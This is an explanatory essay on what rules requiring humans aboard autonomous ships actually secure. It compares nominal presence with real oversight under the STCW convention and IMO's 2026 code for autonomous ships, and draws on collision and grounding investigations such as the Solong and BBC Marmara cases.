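# What mandated human presence aboard autonomous systems actually secures

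## Ships, crews and the difference between presence and oversight

Mandated human presence is a legal requirement that a qualified person be physically present while a machine runs, even if the machine can do most of the work by itself. Airliners carry pilots although an autopilot flies most of the route. Some trains that can drive themselves still have a driver in the cab, and many cars with automated steering need a licensed person behind the wheel. Recent laws on artificial intelligence have a related requirement that people oversee what a system does. The usual reason is safety, since someone should be there when automation fails. But a rule that requires only presence doesn't prevent that person from being asleep or reacting too late.

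Merchant shipping has some of the oldest and most detailed rules requiring people aboard, and shipowners are now trying out vessels that those rules were not written for. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to varying degrees without human interaction. The MASS Code covers cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary; IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030. Before then, governments have to decide which of today's crew roles must still be filled aboard the new ships, which depends on what each role is for.

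### Who runs a ship under way

A ship at sea runs day and night, so its crew divides the day into watches. A watch is a period in which a named person is responsible for navigating the ship or running its engines.

The European Union's *Council Directive 94/58/EC* (1994) defined the master as the person having command of a ship. The master has final authority and legal responsibility for the ship's safety but cannot always be on the bridge, the control room from which the crew navigates. An officer of the watch stands in for much of the voyage. Under *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, a chapter of the international code on seafarers' training, this officer is the master's representative and has primary responsibility for safe navigation. The officer must keep the watch on the bridge and may not leave until another officer takes over. If the master comes to the bridge, the officer remains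 responsible until the master expressly assumes responsibility and both of them understand this.

Much of the officer's job is to check course, position and speed against the plan, and to test the automatic pilot by hand at least once a watch. The officer must call the master at once if visibility drops, traffic looks worrying, the steering fails or there is any doubt, but must not wait for the master to arrive before acting. The officer has standing permission to use the helm, the engines and the whistle.

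The lookout has the narrower task of watching and listening continuously for danger and for people in distress. The same standards require the lookout's full attention and forbid any other duty that could interfere. The person steering does not count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear view all round. In daylight, the officer of the watch may be the only lookout, but only after weighing weather, visibility and traffic, and only if help can reach the bridge immediately. At night, a second person must be there, usually a rating (a crew member below officer rank). *STCW Table A-II/4* lists skills such as steering to helm orders, changing between automatic pilot and hand steering, and reporting the approximate bearing of a light or a sound.

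The chief engineer heads a separate set of watches for the engine room. An engineering watch is a period of responsibility during which the officer's physical presence in the machinery spaces "may or may not be required". When the engine room runs unattended, alarms sound on the bridge, and the duty engineer must be immediately available and on call. The watchkeeping standards thus require someone to be on the bridge, but can allow the engine room to be empty if an engineer is able to get there. Long before anyone wrote a code for autonomous ships, regulators had accepted that a person could be responsible for a machine without being beside it.

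### Where the duty to carry people comes from

In the preamble to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), governments acknowledge that IMO's older instruments were all written on the assumption that some minimum crew would be aboard. This assumption appears mainly in four treaties and takes a different form in each.

The most general crewing rule is in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), in force since 1994. Article 94 obliges the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers and has a crew suitable in skills and numbers. The article therefore requires people, but the phrase "in the charge of" does not by itself specify where they must be.

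The *Ships' manning* regulation in SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, commits governments to ensuring that all ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned" for the safety of life. Governments also issue each ship a minimum safe manning document, which certifies the smallest crew with which it may sail. The standard requires a result, since a crew has to be sufficient for something, but the document the ship carries as evidence is a list of people.

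The 1972 collision regulations come closest to requiring only a result. Rule 5, quoted in IMO's *COLREG*, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by whatever other means suit the conditions, so that those in charge can fully judge the situation and the risk of collision. The rule places this duty on the vessel and specifies neither the rank nor the number of people needed. Sight and hearing are human senses, but the text leaves open whether a camera and a microphone can supply them.

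STCW, the convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping, requires a trained person to be in a particular place. Regulation VIII/2, as reproduced in *STCW Chapter VIII Watch keeping*, requires the officer of the watch to be "physically present on the navigating bridge or in a directly associated location". The convention also requires a result, a safe and continuous watch, but an outsider can check only the location.

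A ship can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. Suppose a ship's cameras and software detected every hazard better than any human lookout, and nobody stood on the bridge. The owner might argue that the ship complied with Rule 5, but it would plainly be in breach of STCW. Conversely, an officer dozing in the bridge chair is physically present, as regulation VIII/2 requires, but the ship is not keeping a proper lookout.

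### What "autonomous" means at sea

In 2021 the IMO finished reviewing its safety treaties to find provisions that would impede ships with fewer people aboard or none. For the review, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out these degrees, and people in the industry still use them as shorthand.

| Degree | Who or what controls the ship | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
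| One | Seafarers, with automated processes and decision support; some operations may run unsupervised at times | Seafarers, ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | Seafarers, available to take control |
| Three | People at another location | No seafarers |
| Four | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not specified |

The scale combines two questions, who controls the ship and who is aboard, so its degrees do not simply run from a full crew to an empty ship. A ship at degree two has seafarers aboard who are not controlling it, and the definition of degree four does not exclude a crew. A ship can also change degree during a voyage, for instance by letting software navigate in open water and returning control to its officers near port.

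In the MASS Code, "autonomous" describes equipment and processes rather than whole ships. Equipment or a process is autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. A control action can be gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. A ship may therefore have autonomous collision avoidance and an entirely conventional engine room. More automation does not in itself make a ship a MASS. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) explains that automated or remote control must replace functions of the onboard crew, and that the code can apply to a ship that still has its crew.

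A highly automated ship may carry everyone it carried before, for both practical and legal reasons. Navigation software does not fight fires, lash containers or replace a pump. IMO's review of its treaties identified firefighting, the stowing and securing of cargo, and maintenance as areas where the rules assume action by personnel. The software is also approved only for certain conditions, and somebody or something has to cope when the ship leaves them. Unless the flag state accepts another arrangement, the law requires the STCW officer to be on the bridge and the crew to match the manning document, however well the ship steers itself.

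### From aboard to able to act

An invented example helps show what the officer on such a bridge adds. A 120-metre container ship is on a coastal passage at 02:40, making 15 knots, which is a nautical mile every four minutes. A navigation system follows the route and alters course for other traffic. The second officer has the watch, with a rating as lookout. Right ahead is a small wooden fishing boat, nearly stationary, with one dim light. Its radar echo is so weak that the system has discarded it as noise, so the ship will not turn.

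Suppose the second officer has gone to the galley for coffee and sent the lookout on a fire patrol. Both are aboard, and the crew list matches the manning document, but nobody is on the bridge. This is a clear breach, and anyone who looked in would notice it.

If the officer is instead in the bridge chair, reading messages on a phone, the post is filled, but the ship still goes the same four minutes with nobody looking out of the window.

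An officer can be wide awake and studying the display yet miss a fishing boat, because the display shows only what the system has accepted as a vessel. The officer then lacks what the MASS Code calls situational awareness, which means perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what comes next. The older watchkeeping standards already treat this awareness as something that takes effort to build. An officer coming on watch may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark, and must first confirm the ship's position, course and speed, the vessels nearby, and any equipment that is not working properly.

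Suppose the officer does look up, sees the light, and understands that it is a boat and that the system is ignoring it. The boat is now a third of a mile away, which leaves 80 seconds. The officer has to override the system, change to hand steering and put the helm over, and a ship of this size takes time to respond. The lookout is still below, so the officer has to stop watching the boat to take the wheel. *Standards regarding watchkeeping* calls it "highly dangerous" for an officer under automatic steering to be without assistance and have to break off the lookout to take emergency action.

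The last way to fail is for the officer to lack permission to act. The officer has seen the boat at two miles and knows what to do, but the company's standing orders require a call to its control centre ashore before anyone overrides the navigation system. The call takes longer than the time left to act. Watchkeeping standards on conventional ships guard against this by requiring the officer to act immediately as well as notify the master. Even without a written rule, a company can undo that permission by reprimanding the officer for an unnecessary override.

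A person can be aboard but away from the post, at the post but inattentive, attentive but uninformed, or informed but unable or unauthorised to act in time. Presence means that a qualified person is physically where the rule requires, aboard and at the post, whatever that person is doing. Oversight means that a person follows what the system does, understands it, and is able and authorised to correct or stop it in time. Nominal presence satisfies the rule without providing oversight. The officer was present in every version of the night except the one with the trip to the galley, but the ship did not turn in time in any of them.

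Oversight also does not, by definition, require presence. A person ashore with good sensors and a reliable link might be attentive, informed and able to intervene, though evidence is needed to show whether this works in practice.

Regulators find presence much easier to enforce than attention. An inspector can compare a crew list with a certificate and check a logbook to see who had the watch, but these records don't show what the officer on watch understood. The watchkeeping standards address attention indirectly, by requiring at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, limiting blood alcohol to 0.05 per cent, and banning duties that would interfere with safe navigation. These rules are sensible, but an officer can follow all of them and still be distracted by a phone.

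### Five things a requirement might secure

People who defend mandatory crews want different things from them. Some want a *watch*, meaning someone who keeps looking, notices what the instruments miss and builds up an understanding of the situation. The watchkeeper must be attentive and informed, and a good watch has some value even when the watchkeeper can only warn others.

A *takeover*, in which a person detects a problem and takes control from the system unprompted, requires every condition to hold, including enough time and the authority to act. A handover demands less of the person because the system detects the problem and passes control to them. It still depends on how quickly they can grasp a situation they may not have been following.

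Hands-on work needs much less vigilance. To put out a fire, clear a fuel filter or pull someone from the water, a person has to be on the ship, trained for the task and close enough to respond. They may well have been asleep when the alarm went off. On-call engineers work this way, and a crew that oversees the navigation software poorly may be excellent at hands-on work.

A requirement can also provide *someone answerable* in law, a named person with duties and a licence to lose. That person has to be identifiable and have authority, but need not be aboard. Under the MASS Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even from ashore. Recording a name in the log is easy, but it is harder to say whether blaming that person is fair or useful if they had no real chance to prevent the accident.

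Crew requirements also protect jobs. When IMO brings new technology into its rules, the effects on personnel, on board and ashore, are among the factors it weighs. Protecting employment is a legitimate policy aim, but it is distinct from safety, and a rule can achieve it even if the crew's presence is only nominal. A second officer earns the same wage whether or not anyone on the bridge sees a fishing boat, so studies of attention or reaction time can't settle whether a rule that exists to protect jobs is worth its cost.

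## What the code for autonomous ships requires of people

The MASS Code supplements the treaties written for ships with a crew. It applies where the flag state judges that complying with those treaties is impracticable or insufficient. Since the Code is voluntary, it uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". STCW still binds these ships, so the Code's provisions on people must be compatible with that convention's requirement for an officer on the bridge.

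### From treaty review to voluntary code

After IMO finished reviewing its treaties in 2021, governments negotiated the Code in its Maritime Safety Committee. A working group met for a week in autumn 2025, focusing on the provisions about people. The committee adopted the text at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) describes the debate, and IMO published the Code as an annex in July.

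The committee put off some of the hardest questions about people. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on how humans and automation interact, but the committee deferred the proposal to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will use the voluntary Code and report how it works. The Cook Islands objected that the draft took too little account of the human element, including what would happen to seafarers' jobs. For the training and watchkeeping of remote crews, the committee settled on general provisions now, guidance during the experience-building phase, and binding standards later.

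Under the committee's road map, governments would adopt a mandatory code and a new chapter of SOLAS in 2030, and the code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, on the understanding that the committee may revisit it.

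As of early December 2026, nobody has designed the experience-building phase, because the working group ran out of time in May. The job passed to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December. The draft instructions for that session include a framework for the phase, a template specifying which data companies report, and detailed requests to IMO's specialist bodies to review the Code.

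### What the people in charge should be able to do

The Code's main provisions on oversight, in section 8.7, cover the onboard crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre.

All of these people should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. This is very close to oversight, and well beyond presence. But the paragraph describes abilities, and a well-trained officer reading messages on a phone still has the ability to supervise.

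The next paragraph comes closer to requiring attention. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". IMO's reason is that operating such a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". Nobody could meet this standard if it is read literally, because any change of control close to other ships carries some risk, and no one stays equally prepared through every minute of a night watch.

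The last paragraph of the section places part of the burden on whoever designs and runs the ship. The crew member or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. This requirement is sensible for a handover, because the designer can make the system warn them earlier.

It is much less help in a takeover, where there is no warning. The navigation system that discarded a fishing boat's echo as noise would not warn anyone, because it had not detected a problem. The Code's examples of alerts include equipment failure, entry into a fallback state (a predefined safer condition for a ship that has left the limits it was approved for), and a critical system that is about to exceed the conditions it was designed for. All of these depend on the system detecting its own problem. With the fishing boat,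 the officer's time to respond starts when he or she looks up, and no designer can guarantee that it will be ample. The Code uses "take over" both when the system gives a warning and when it does not.

Section 10.7, on "controllability", turns the same demands into requirements for software. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information and confirm that it has received their commands. It should let them check at any time whether the system is performing well, and adjust or override it "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". Section 10.7 is more useful than a general instruction to officers to be vigilant, because an inspector could cite it against a company whose software hides what it has filtered out.

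For navigation, the code also has a rule about the override itself, in section 16.5. A person should be able to override the navigation system from any location where navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and allow someone to take control "immediately". That word applies to the switch, so an override can fully meet the standard even if an officer needs a minute to work out what the lights ahead are and which way to turn.

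### The master and the watch

Every MASS should have a human master in every mode of operation, including when software makes all the decisions. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. Before command passes to a centre, between people within a centre, or from one centre to another, the incoming master should have enough time to establish situational awareness and become familiar with the ship.

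A conventional master sleeps on the ship and can reach the bridge within minutes. The provision for several masters on one voyage would allow masters ashore to work in shifts, which might well be an improvement, since the master in charge could always be awake. The Code doesn't require this, though it does give the master access to alerts at all times. The committee also decided that, for now, it needed no separate provisions on which of the master's duties someone else may carry out.

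Under the Code, the master should be physically on board whenever there are "crew or persons" on board, to ensure the safety of personnel and operations. The Code never requires anyone to be aboard an otherwise empty ship, but a flag state can, because it decides which tasks crew must carry out on the ship and sets the minimum safe manning document. This document should now specify whether each post is aboard or ashore. The remote operations centre needs its own manning document for each ship it operates.

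The code is more flexible about watches. Remote operators may keep a safe watch from off the ship, and may share watchkeeping with the crew as long as the lines of authority are clear. They need qualifications at least equal to those in STCW. Their centre should have enough operators to cover every watch it intends to keep, and should not give them tasks they can't do safely and effectively from there.

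The Code refers directly to attention only once, at the end of the section on watchkeeping, where it states that watchkeeping duties should be "designed to maintain operational attentiveness". The older standards tried to protect attention by regulating the watchkeeper's rest, alcohol and other duties. Under the new wording, if a remote operator has nothing to do for five hours and misses an alert in the sixth, the company has to account for how it designed the job as well as how the operator behaved. However, the Code gives no example of a design that keeps people attentive, and a company could copy the sentence into its manual without considering how to achieve this.

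### How a room on land can count as part of the bridge

STCW is harder to satisfy from shore because its only alternative to physical presence on the bridge is presence in "a directly associated location", such as the chartroom or the bridge control room. The Code is voluntary and can't amend the treaty, so paragraph 14.1.3 offers governments a way to interpret the existing wording. A flag state may consider a remote operations centre to be a location directly associated with the bridge, or part of the machinery space.

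If a flag state treats a centre 600 miles from the ship as a "directly associated location", an officer at a desk there meets the requirement of physical presence. STCW's other watchkeeping rules, including those on rest and on relieving the watch, can then apply to that officer as they would on the bridge. This is the stated purpose of the paragraph, and it has some merit. Without it, a flag state would have to treat every remote watch as a breach of STCW or exempt it some other way, and remote operators might end up with fewer duties than the officers they replaced.

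Yet the paragraph stretches the original exception a long way. An officer in the chartroom is still on the ship, can feel it roll and is a few steps from the window, while an officer 600 miles away depends on cameras, sensors and a data link. Elsewhere the Code requires that link to be good enough for safe operation and to withstand a single failure, but under paragraph 14.1.3 the centre's status does not depend on any test of what people there can see or do.

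The code also keeps the form of the old rule. An inspector can still check that a qualified person was in the right room, though the room is now on land. That person's presence can be merely nominal there, as it could be aboard the ship.

One delegation, which IMO does not name, objected before the adoption. It argued that the new paragraphs should not alter mandatory requirements such as bridge watchkeeping, though it accepted that interpretations might vary. It said governments had too little experience of how remote operations centres perform to decide whether one could count as directly associated with the bridge. They should judge this, it argued, on evidence from the experience-building phase. The committee sent the question to the working group, which reaffirmed the text.

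Governments that forbid remote watches can still gain experience of them under the Code. A flag state can issue provisional certificates that let a ship start operating while still under test, for a set period and in a set area, with extra safeguards such as a different mode of operation from the one planned. The state could have the shore centre keep a full watch while an officer also keeps one on the bridge, and compare the two. A government that did this before accepting the centre would largely have met the delegation's objection. Paragraph 14.1.3 permits this order, but it also lets a government accept the centre first and make the comparison afterwards.

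A flag state's reading may not be final, either. During the debate, another state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of these ships into its waters, so a ship whose flag state allows the watch to be kept from shore might still need someone on the bridge to enter a coastal state's waters.

### Three crews

The table shows who has to be where on three ships, assuming each flag state follows the Code. The entries for the second and third ships also depend on the flag state accepting the shore centre under paragraph 14.1.3.

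| Ship | Master | Navigational watch |
|---|---|---|
| Full crew, autonomous navigation | Aboard | On the bridge, or at a shore centre if the flag state accepts one |
| Two maintenance workers aboard, ship operated from shore | Aboard | At the shore centre |
| Nobody aboard | At a shore centre | At a shore centre |

The container ship that was closing on a fishing boat at 02:40 has a full crew. The Code covers its navigation system even though people aboard handle everything else. If the company has no shore centre, the software doesn't change who must be where. STCW still requires the second officer to be on the bridge, with a second person as lookout at night. The Code adds that the officer should understand the system, be prepared to take over from it, and have an override that works immediately.

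If the company opens a shore centre and the flag state accepts it, the watch can move there while the crew stays on the ship. The master should be aboard because other people are, but the Code does not require the master to be awake or on the bridge. The Code by itself would then allow a ship with a full crew to cross a shipping lane at night with its bridge empty and a remote operator on watch. The flag state could rule this out in the manning document, and the collision regulations would still require a proper lookout by sight and hearing.

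Two technicians might spend a day replacing a cooling pump on a ship that normally sails with no one aboard. They are not "onboard crew", which the Code defines as a master, officers or operational staff. But they are "persons", so a master should be aboard with them, though the remote operators can keep navigating. Responsibility for the ship has to pass from the master ashore to the one aboard. The provision on giving a new master time to get to know the ship covers transfers to, within and between shore centres, but not from a centre to a ship. The general requirement of ample time has to cover this small gap.

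A master aboard gives the technicians someone with authority over the whole ship, which matters if a compartment floods or the remote operators want to start an engine. But some of the Code's other provisions may protect the technicians more directly, and these work whether or not the master is paying attention. The ship should have measures to stop anyone ashore, or the software, from starting machinery that a person aboard is servicing, and its fire-extinguishing systems should give a warning on board before they discharge.

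The rule about the master has no exception for ships tied up in port or for half-hour visits. Taken literally, it would apply even when a harbour pilot is the only person aboard. Flag states will have to decide how strictly to interpret it. An owner who must find a master for every visit has a reason to ask for a lenient interpretation, or to postpone repairs so that several can be done in one visit.

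When nobody is aboard, the master has to be at a remote operations centre, which has to keep an appropriate and effective watch. If the link to the ship fails, the ship should go into a fallback state, and someone at the centre should know that it has happened. While the link is down, the master is still responsible for the ship but can't reach it. The Code expects designers to plan for this, so the ship's machinery should be able to support the fallback state when connectivity is lost.

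The Code's chapters on manning and on search and rescue contradict each other when an empty ship rescues people. If the ship picks up two people from a sinking yacht, there are persons on board, so under the manning chapter the master should be physically on board too. Under the search and rescue chapter, those two people communicate with the remote operations centre, and the drafters plainly did not expect a master to join them. The rescue chapter must be right here, since no one would want a ship to leave people in the water for lack of a master. The conflict suggests that the drafters of the manning chapter had planned visits in mind when they wrote "persons".

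### What the Code leaves unmeasured

The IMO Code and its annexes set no takeover time, no limit on how many ships one operator may watch, and no test of whether a watchkeeper is attentive. They use "ample", "sufficient" or "timely" where they might have given a number.

The drafters deliberately set no limit on ships per person, since they clearly expected one person to follow several. Displays that show alerts for more than one ship should sort them by ship and let an operator delegate some of the ships to another desk. A centre with several ships should have a master plan for its watches, approved by every flag state involved. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, "it may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. Each ship should have only one master at a time, but nothing prevents one person from being master of several ships at once.

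Most of the approval process concerns equipment. Before approval, the company submits a plan for verifying that the ship's autonomous and remote functions work. The plan should cover high-risk components, unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and fallback states, among other things. The list does not include how quickly and how well an operator takes over. Remote operators should help validate the systems in realistic scenarios and should demonstrate that they can do their jobs. A flag state could time a takeover on either occasion, but neither provision requires it to.

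The code comes closest to measuring attention in the task allocation summary, a document that divides the work between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload and the "cognitive support" they get, which makes it a good place to identify jobs that are too busy or too dull. But the code sets no threshold, so two flag states could reach opposite conclusions from the same summary.

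The model certificates and the annex on describing a ship's operations also leave limits to be filled in. The form for a remote operations centre has a blank table for its limitations and lists "human element" and "number of control stations" as possible entries. The annex gives an example traffic limit of at most "X" ships within six nautical miles. The code does give a number for a simpler matter, the minimum of 30 days that companies should keep the ship's electronic records.

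### Should there be numbers?

Leaving numbers out is defensible. A goal-based rule sets the result a ship must achieve and lets the designer choose the means. One of the Code's stated aims is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology, and a figure based on the ships of 2026 could become such a barrier by 2032. Kei (2026), writing for ABS in *MASS Momentum*, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, aboard or ashore, and no single crewing rule would suit the whole of it. ABS is a classification society, a company that surveys ships against technical standards. Such companies earn money from assessing autonomous ships case by case, but that doesn't make the point wrong.

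The time available to avoid a collision is the distance between where the officer could first see the danger and where the ship must begin to turn, divided by the vessels' closing speed. If the officer of the container ship, travelling at 15 knots, could see a stationary boat at two miles and must begin turning half a mile from it, there are six minutes to act. If the boat is instead approaching head-on at 15 knots, there are three. A takeover time of five minutes would be adequate for the stationary boat but too long to avoid a collision with the approaching one.

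The defence, however, fits some parts of the Code better than others. IMO records that the working group wrote parts I and II as prescriptive provisions and only part III as goal-based. The rules on oversight, software, masters and watches are all in part II. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by another classification society, nevertheless calls the whole Code goal-based, as does the Code's own list of principles.

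The chapters of part III state a goal, then the functions the ship needs to reach it, and in many cases an "expected performance" against which someone can check the design. The override rule has an expected performance, so an inspector can test whether the switch is simple and independent. The phrase "ample time" has none. The provisions on human oversight therefore lack both the fixed figure of a traditional rule and the checkable performance that is supposed to replace it in a goal-based rule.

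A company could easily comply in name only by stating in its application that operators will have ample time. The flag state could accept this because it has no figure to check it against. Both may be sincere, and a collision may be the first evidence that operators had too little time. The risk is greatest where governments lack specialists. In the committee's debate, delegations warned that many developing countries are short of the technical expertise needed to oversee these ships. Shipowners can also choose where to register. Making the Code mandatory would not by itself solve this, since "shall have ample time" is as hard to enforce as "should".

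Companies could also meet a universal number in name only. If the rule were 60 seconds, they could demonstrate it with a rested operator who knew the alarm was coming. It would be better for each company to state two times for its own ship: the time available in the worst traffic it wants approval for, and the time its operators need. It would then show by trial that the second is shorter, using operators who are partway through an ordinary watch and not expecting a test. Experiments on takeovers suggest how to run such a trial, and both figures could go in documents the Code already has, namely the description of the ship's operating limits and the plan for verifying its systems.

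The experience-building phase could supply some of the evidence on whether operators have enough time to take over. Ships under the Code should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and the system's automated decisions, so companies could work out how long real takeovers took and how many ships the operator was watching during them. Whether companies have to report this depends on the template that the committee is due to draft in December. If the template omits these figures, governments may have to rely on companies' assurances that operators had enough time when they write the mandatory code.

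## Attention: when the person on the bridge is not watching

On a ship's bridge, attention means looking and listening for danger often enough to notice it while the ship can still avoid it. An officer can be at the post, qualified and awake without doing this, and usually nobody would find out. Only after an accident do investigators compare the ship's track and radar with the bridge recordings to work out what the officer should have seen, and when. Their reports show in detail how attention fails, but are much less useful for estimating how often it fails.

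### The Solong

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber estuary on England's east coast. The basic facts are in the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2025), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The Solong had left Grangemouth in Scotland the evening before, bound for Rotterdam on a route it had used before. Its master, Vladimir Motin, kept the watch until shortly before 23:00, then handed over to the second officer and went to bed. At about 01:30 the ship turned onto a heading of roughly 150 degrees and, apart from one slight deviation, held it for the next eight hours. Motin returned at 07:00 and took the watch alone. Visibility varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge.

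At 09:47 the Solong ran into the tanker's side at about 16 knots and tore open a tank of aviation fuel, which caught fire. Rescuers never found Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman who had been at the Solong's bow. The rest of both crews escaped in lifeboats.

The tanker was 183 metres long and had been at anchor since the previous evening, so it was not hard to detect. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's account of the trial, *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026), the Solong's systems showed the tanker for more than 30 minutes before the collision, and a person could have seen it for 12. The 12 minutes are hard to reconcile with MAIB's visibility figures, because at 16 knots the Solong would have covered over three miles in that time. Two miles of visibility would have given Motin seven and a half minutes, and a quarter of a mile would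 have given him less than one. Radar could still have shown him the tanker in fog.

A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026. The verdict did not establish what he had been doing on the bridge, so the judge had to decide this before sentencing him. Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, considered whether Motin had not been looking and never knew the tanker was there, or had seen it and then failed to steer, stop or warn anyone.

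Motin gave the second account, saying he had identified the risk at eight miles, watched the tanker by eye from three, and planned to turn at one. He said he then pressed the wrong button when switching from autopilot to hand steering, and took the lack of response for a steering fault. Baker, the judge, did not believe him. The two buttons had stickers showing a robot's head and a ship's wheel, and Motin had sailed with them for months. Baker was also sure that Motin thought half a mile was enough for an emergency stop, yet Motin had neither ordered one nor sounded the general alarm. For a full minute after the impact he did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overloading, which suggested to Baker that the collision had taken him by surprise.

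Baker concluded that Motin had more likely kept no proper lookout since about 09:00, ten minutes before the radar first picked up the tanker. For 20 to 30 minutes of that time, the chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with Motin, who was responsible for the lookout. As the Solong came towards them, several of the tanker's crew wondered whether anyone was on its bridge.

On 5 February Baker sentenced Motin to six years in prison. The judge regarded failing to look as somewhat less culpable than knowingly sailing on into a tanker, as Motin claimed to have done. Motin had 40 years at sea and no significant earlier incident, but he had routinely sailed with the watch alarm off, and Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen".

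The ruling does not establish why Motin stopped looking or what he was doing instead. MAIB's investigation covers watchkeeping, crewing and fatigue on both ships and may explain this, but its final report does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

### What a watch alarm can detect

Motin had left switched off its bridge navigational watch alarm system, or watch alarm, which sounds and calls others if the watchkeeper does not respond at intervals. SOLAS requires the alarm to be on whenever a ship is under way at sea. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2023), IMO prescribes that the alarm stay silent for a set period of between 3 and 12 minutes, then escalate until someone resets it.

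| What happens | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light comes on on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who could help | 5 min | 14 min |

With the alarm on its longest setting, a ship making 15 knots covers just over three miles between the officer's last response and the alarm sounding in the master's cabin. If the officer fell asleep just after a reset with a fishing boat two miles ahead, the ship would hit it in eight minutes, before the first warning light came on. The alarm is better suited to a ship drifting slowly towards a coast.

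It also detects only the absence of a response. The officer can reset it by pressing a button. Some systems also reset when somebody moves the trackball on the radar or electronic chart, or when an infrared sensor picks up movement. IMO's standard refers to inputs that register "physical activity and mental alertness", but a movement sensor can register only the activity, and an officer shifting in a chair to read a phone would reset the system. Moving the trackball is better evidence of alertness, since it means that someone is at least using the display.

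Baker made no finding that a working alarm would have prevented the Solong collision, and said it would be speculative to suggest it. That seems right, because if Motin was awake and chatting with the engineer and the cook, he could have pressed a button every few minutes without once looking ahead. In the fatal collision between the cargo ships Scot Carrier and Karin Høj, a personal tablet distracted the Scot Carrier's watchkeeper, who changed course without checking that it was safe, according to MarineLink's *Watchkeeper Distraction, No Lookouts Led to Fatal Collision*. An alarm might not have prevented that collision either, because a watchkeeper distracted by a tablet can still press a reset button.

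### Asleep with the alarm off

The watch alarm should work well against sleep if it is on. On the night of 24 July 2021, the general cargo ship BBC Marmara was heading up the west coast of Scotland. Its second officer had spent three hours drinking with crewmates at an informal wake before taking the midnight watch, and he drank more beer on the bridge. By 01:00 he was alone. At 02:10 the ship missed a turn, and an alarm on the chart display sounded 15 times before he altered course. By 02:48 the bridge recorder was picking up loud snoring, and at 03:32 the ship ran onto the island of Eilean Trodday at 11 knots.

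The company's rules required a lookout in the dark and a watch alarm at all times. The logbook named a seaman as lookout, but he was not on the bridge. The crew usually left the alarm off because they found it a nuisance to reset, and the master had left its key on the bridge. MAIB concluded that a working alarm should have woken the officer or, failing that, alerted the master. The first snoring came 44 minutes before the grounding, so even at its slowest setting the alarm would have called the rest of the crew with half an hour to spare.

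*MV Kairit* (2025), a report by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU), describes an incident in which no one had been drinking. The Kairit, a small cargo ship, was carrying wheat from Germany to England in October 2024 with exactly the eight crew its certificate required. The chief officer had been up since about 07:00 the day before, through loading and departure, and had at most two hours' rest before starting a seven-hour watch at midnight. At about 05:40 he sent the lookout on a routine safety round, and shortly afterwards he fell asleep in the bridge chair.

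Swedish traffic controllers noticed that the Kairit had missed its next turn and alerted their Danish counterparts. For half an hour the Danes tried to reach the ship by radio and through its owners, without waking the officer on watch. At 06:50 the master came up for his own watch and found the phone ringing, calls coming in on the radio, and the ship a mile and a half off course and heading for the Danish coast. The watch alarm was off, and neither officer could remember whether anyone had turned it on.

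The chief officer's recorded rest met the legal minimum, but MSIU could not check how well he had slept. It described the lookout's absence as less a sign of complacency than "a symptom of systemic pressures", because the same few people had to keep the watch and do the rounds. This explanation fits the Kairit better than the BBC Marmara, because on the BBC Marmara the master supplied the beer. In both cases, though, the officer on watch was on the bridge, as the rules required, until somebody else found out that the ship was in trouble.

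These cases fit a pattern that MAIB reviewed in *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023). Since June 2009, when watch alarms became mandatory, MAIB had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and ships striking objects. In 20 of them, the officer was alone at night or in poor visibility, the watch alarm was off, or both. Crews went without a lookout to get maintenance done, often because the ship carried few people beyond the legal minimum. They turned off the alarm because it annoyed them and the key or code was within reach. Older add-on alarms that only a button press could reset were especially annoying.

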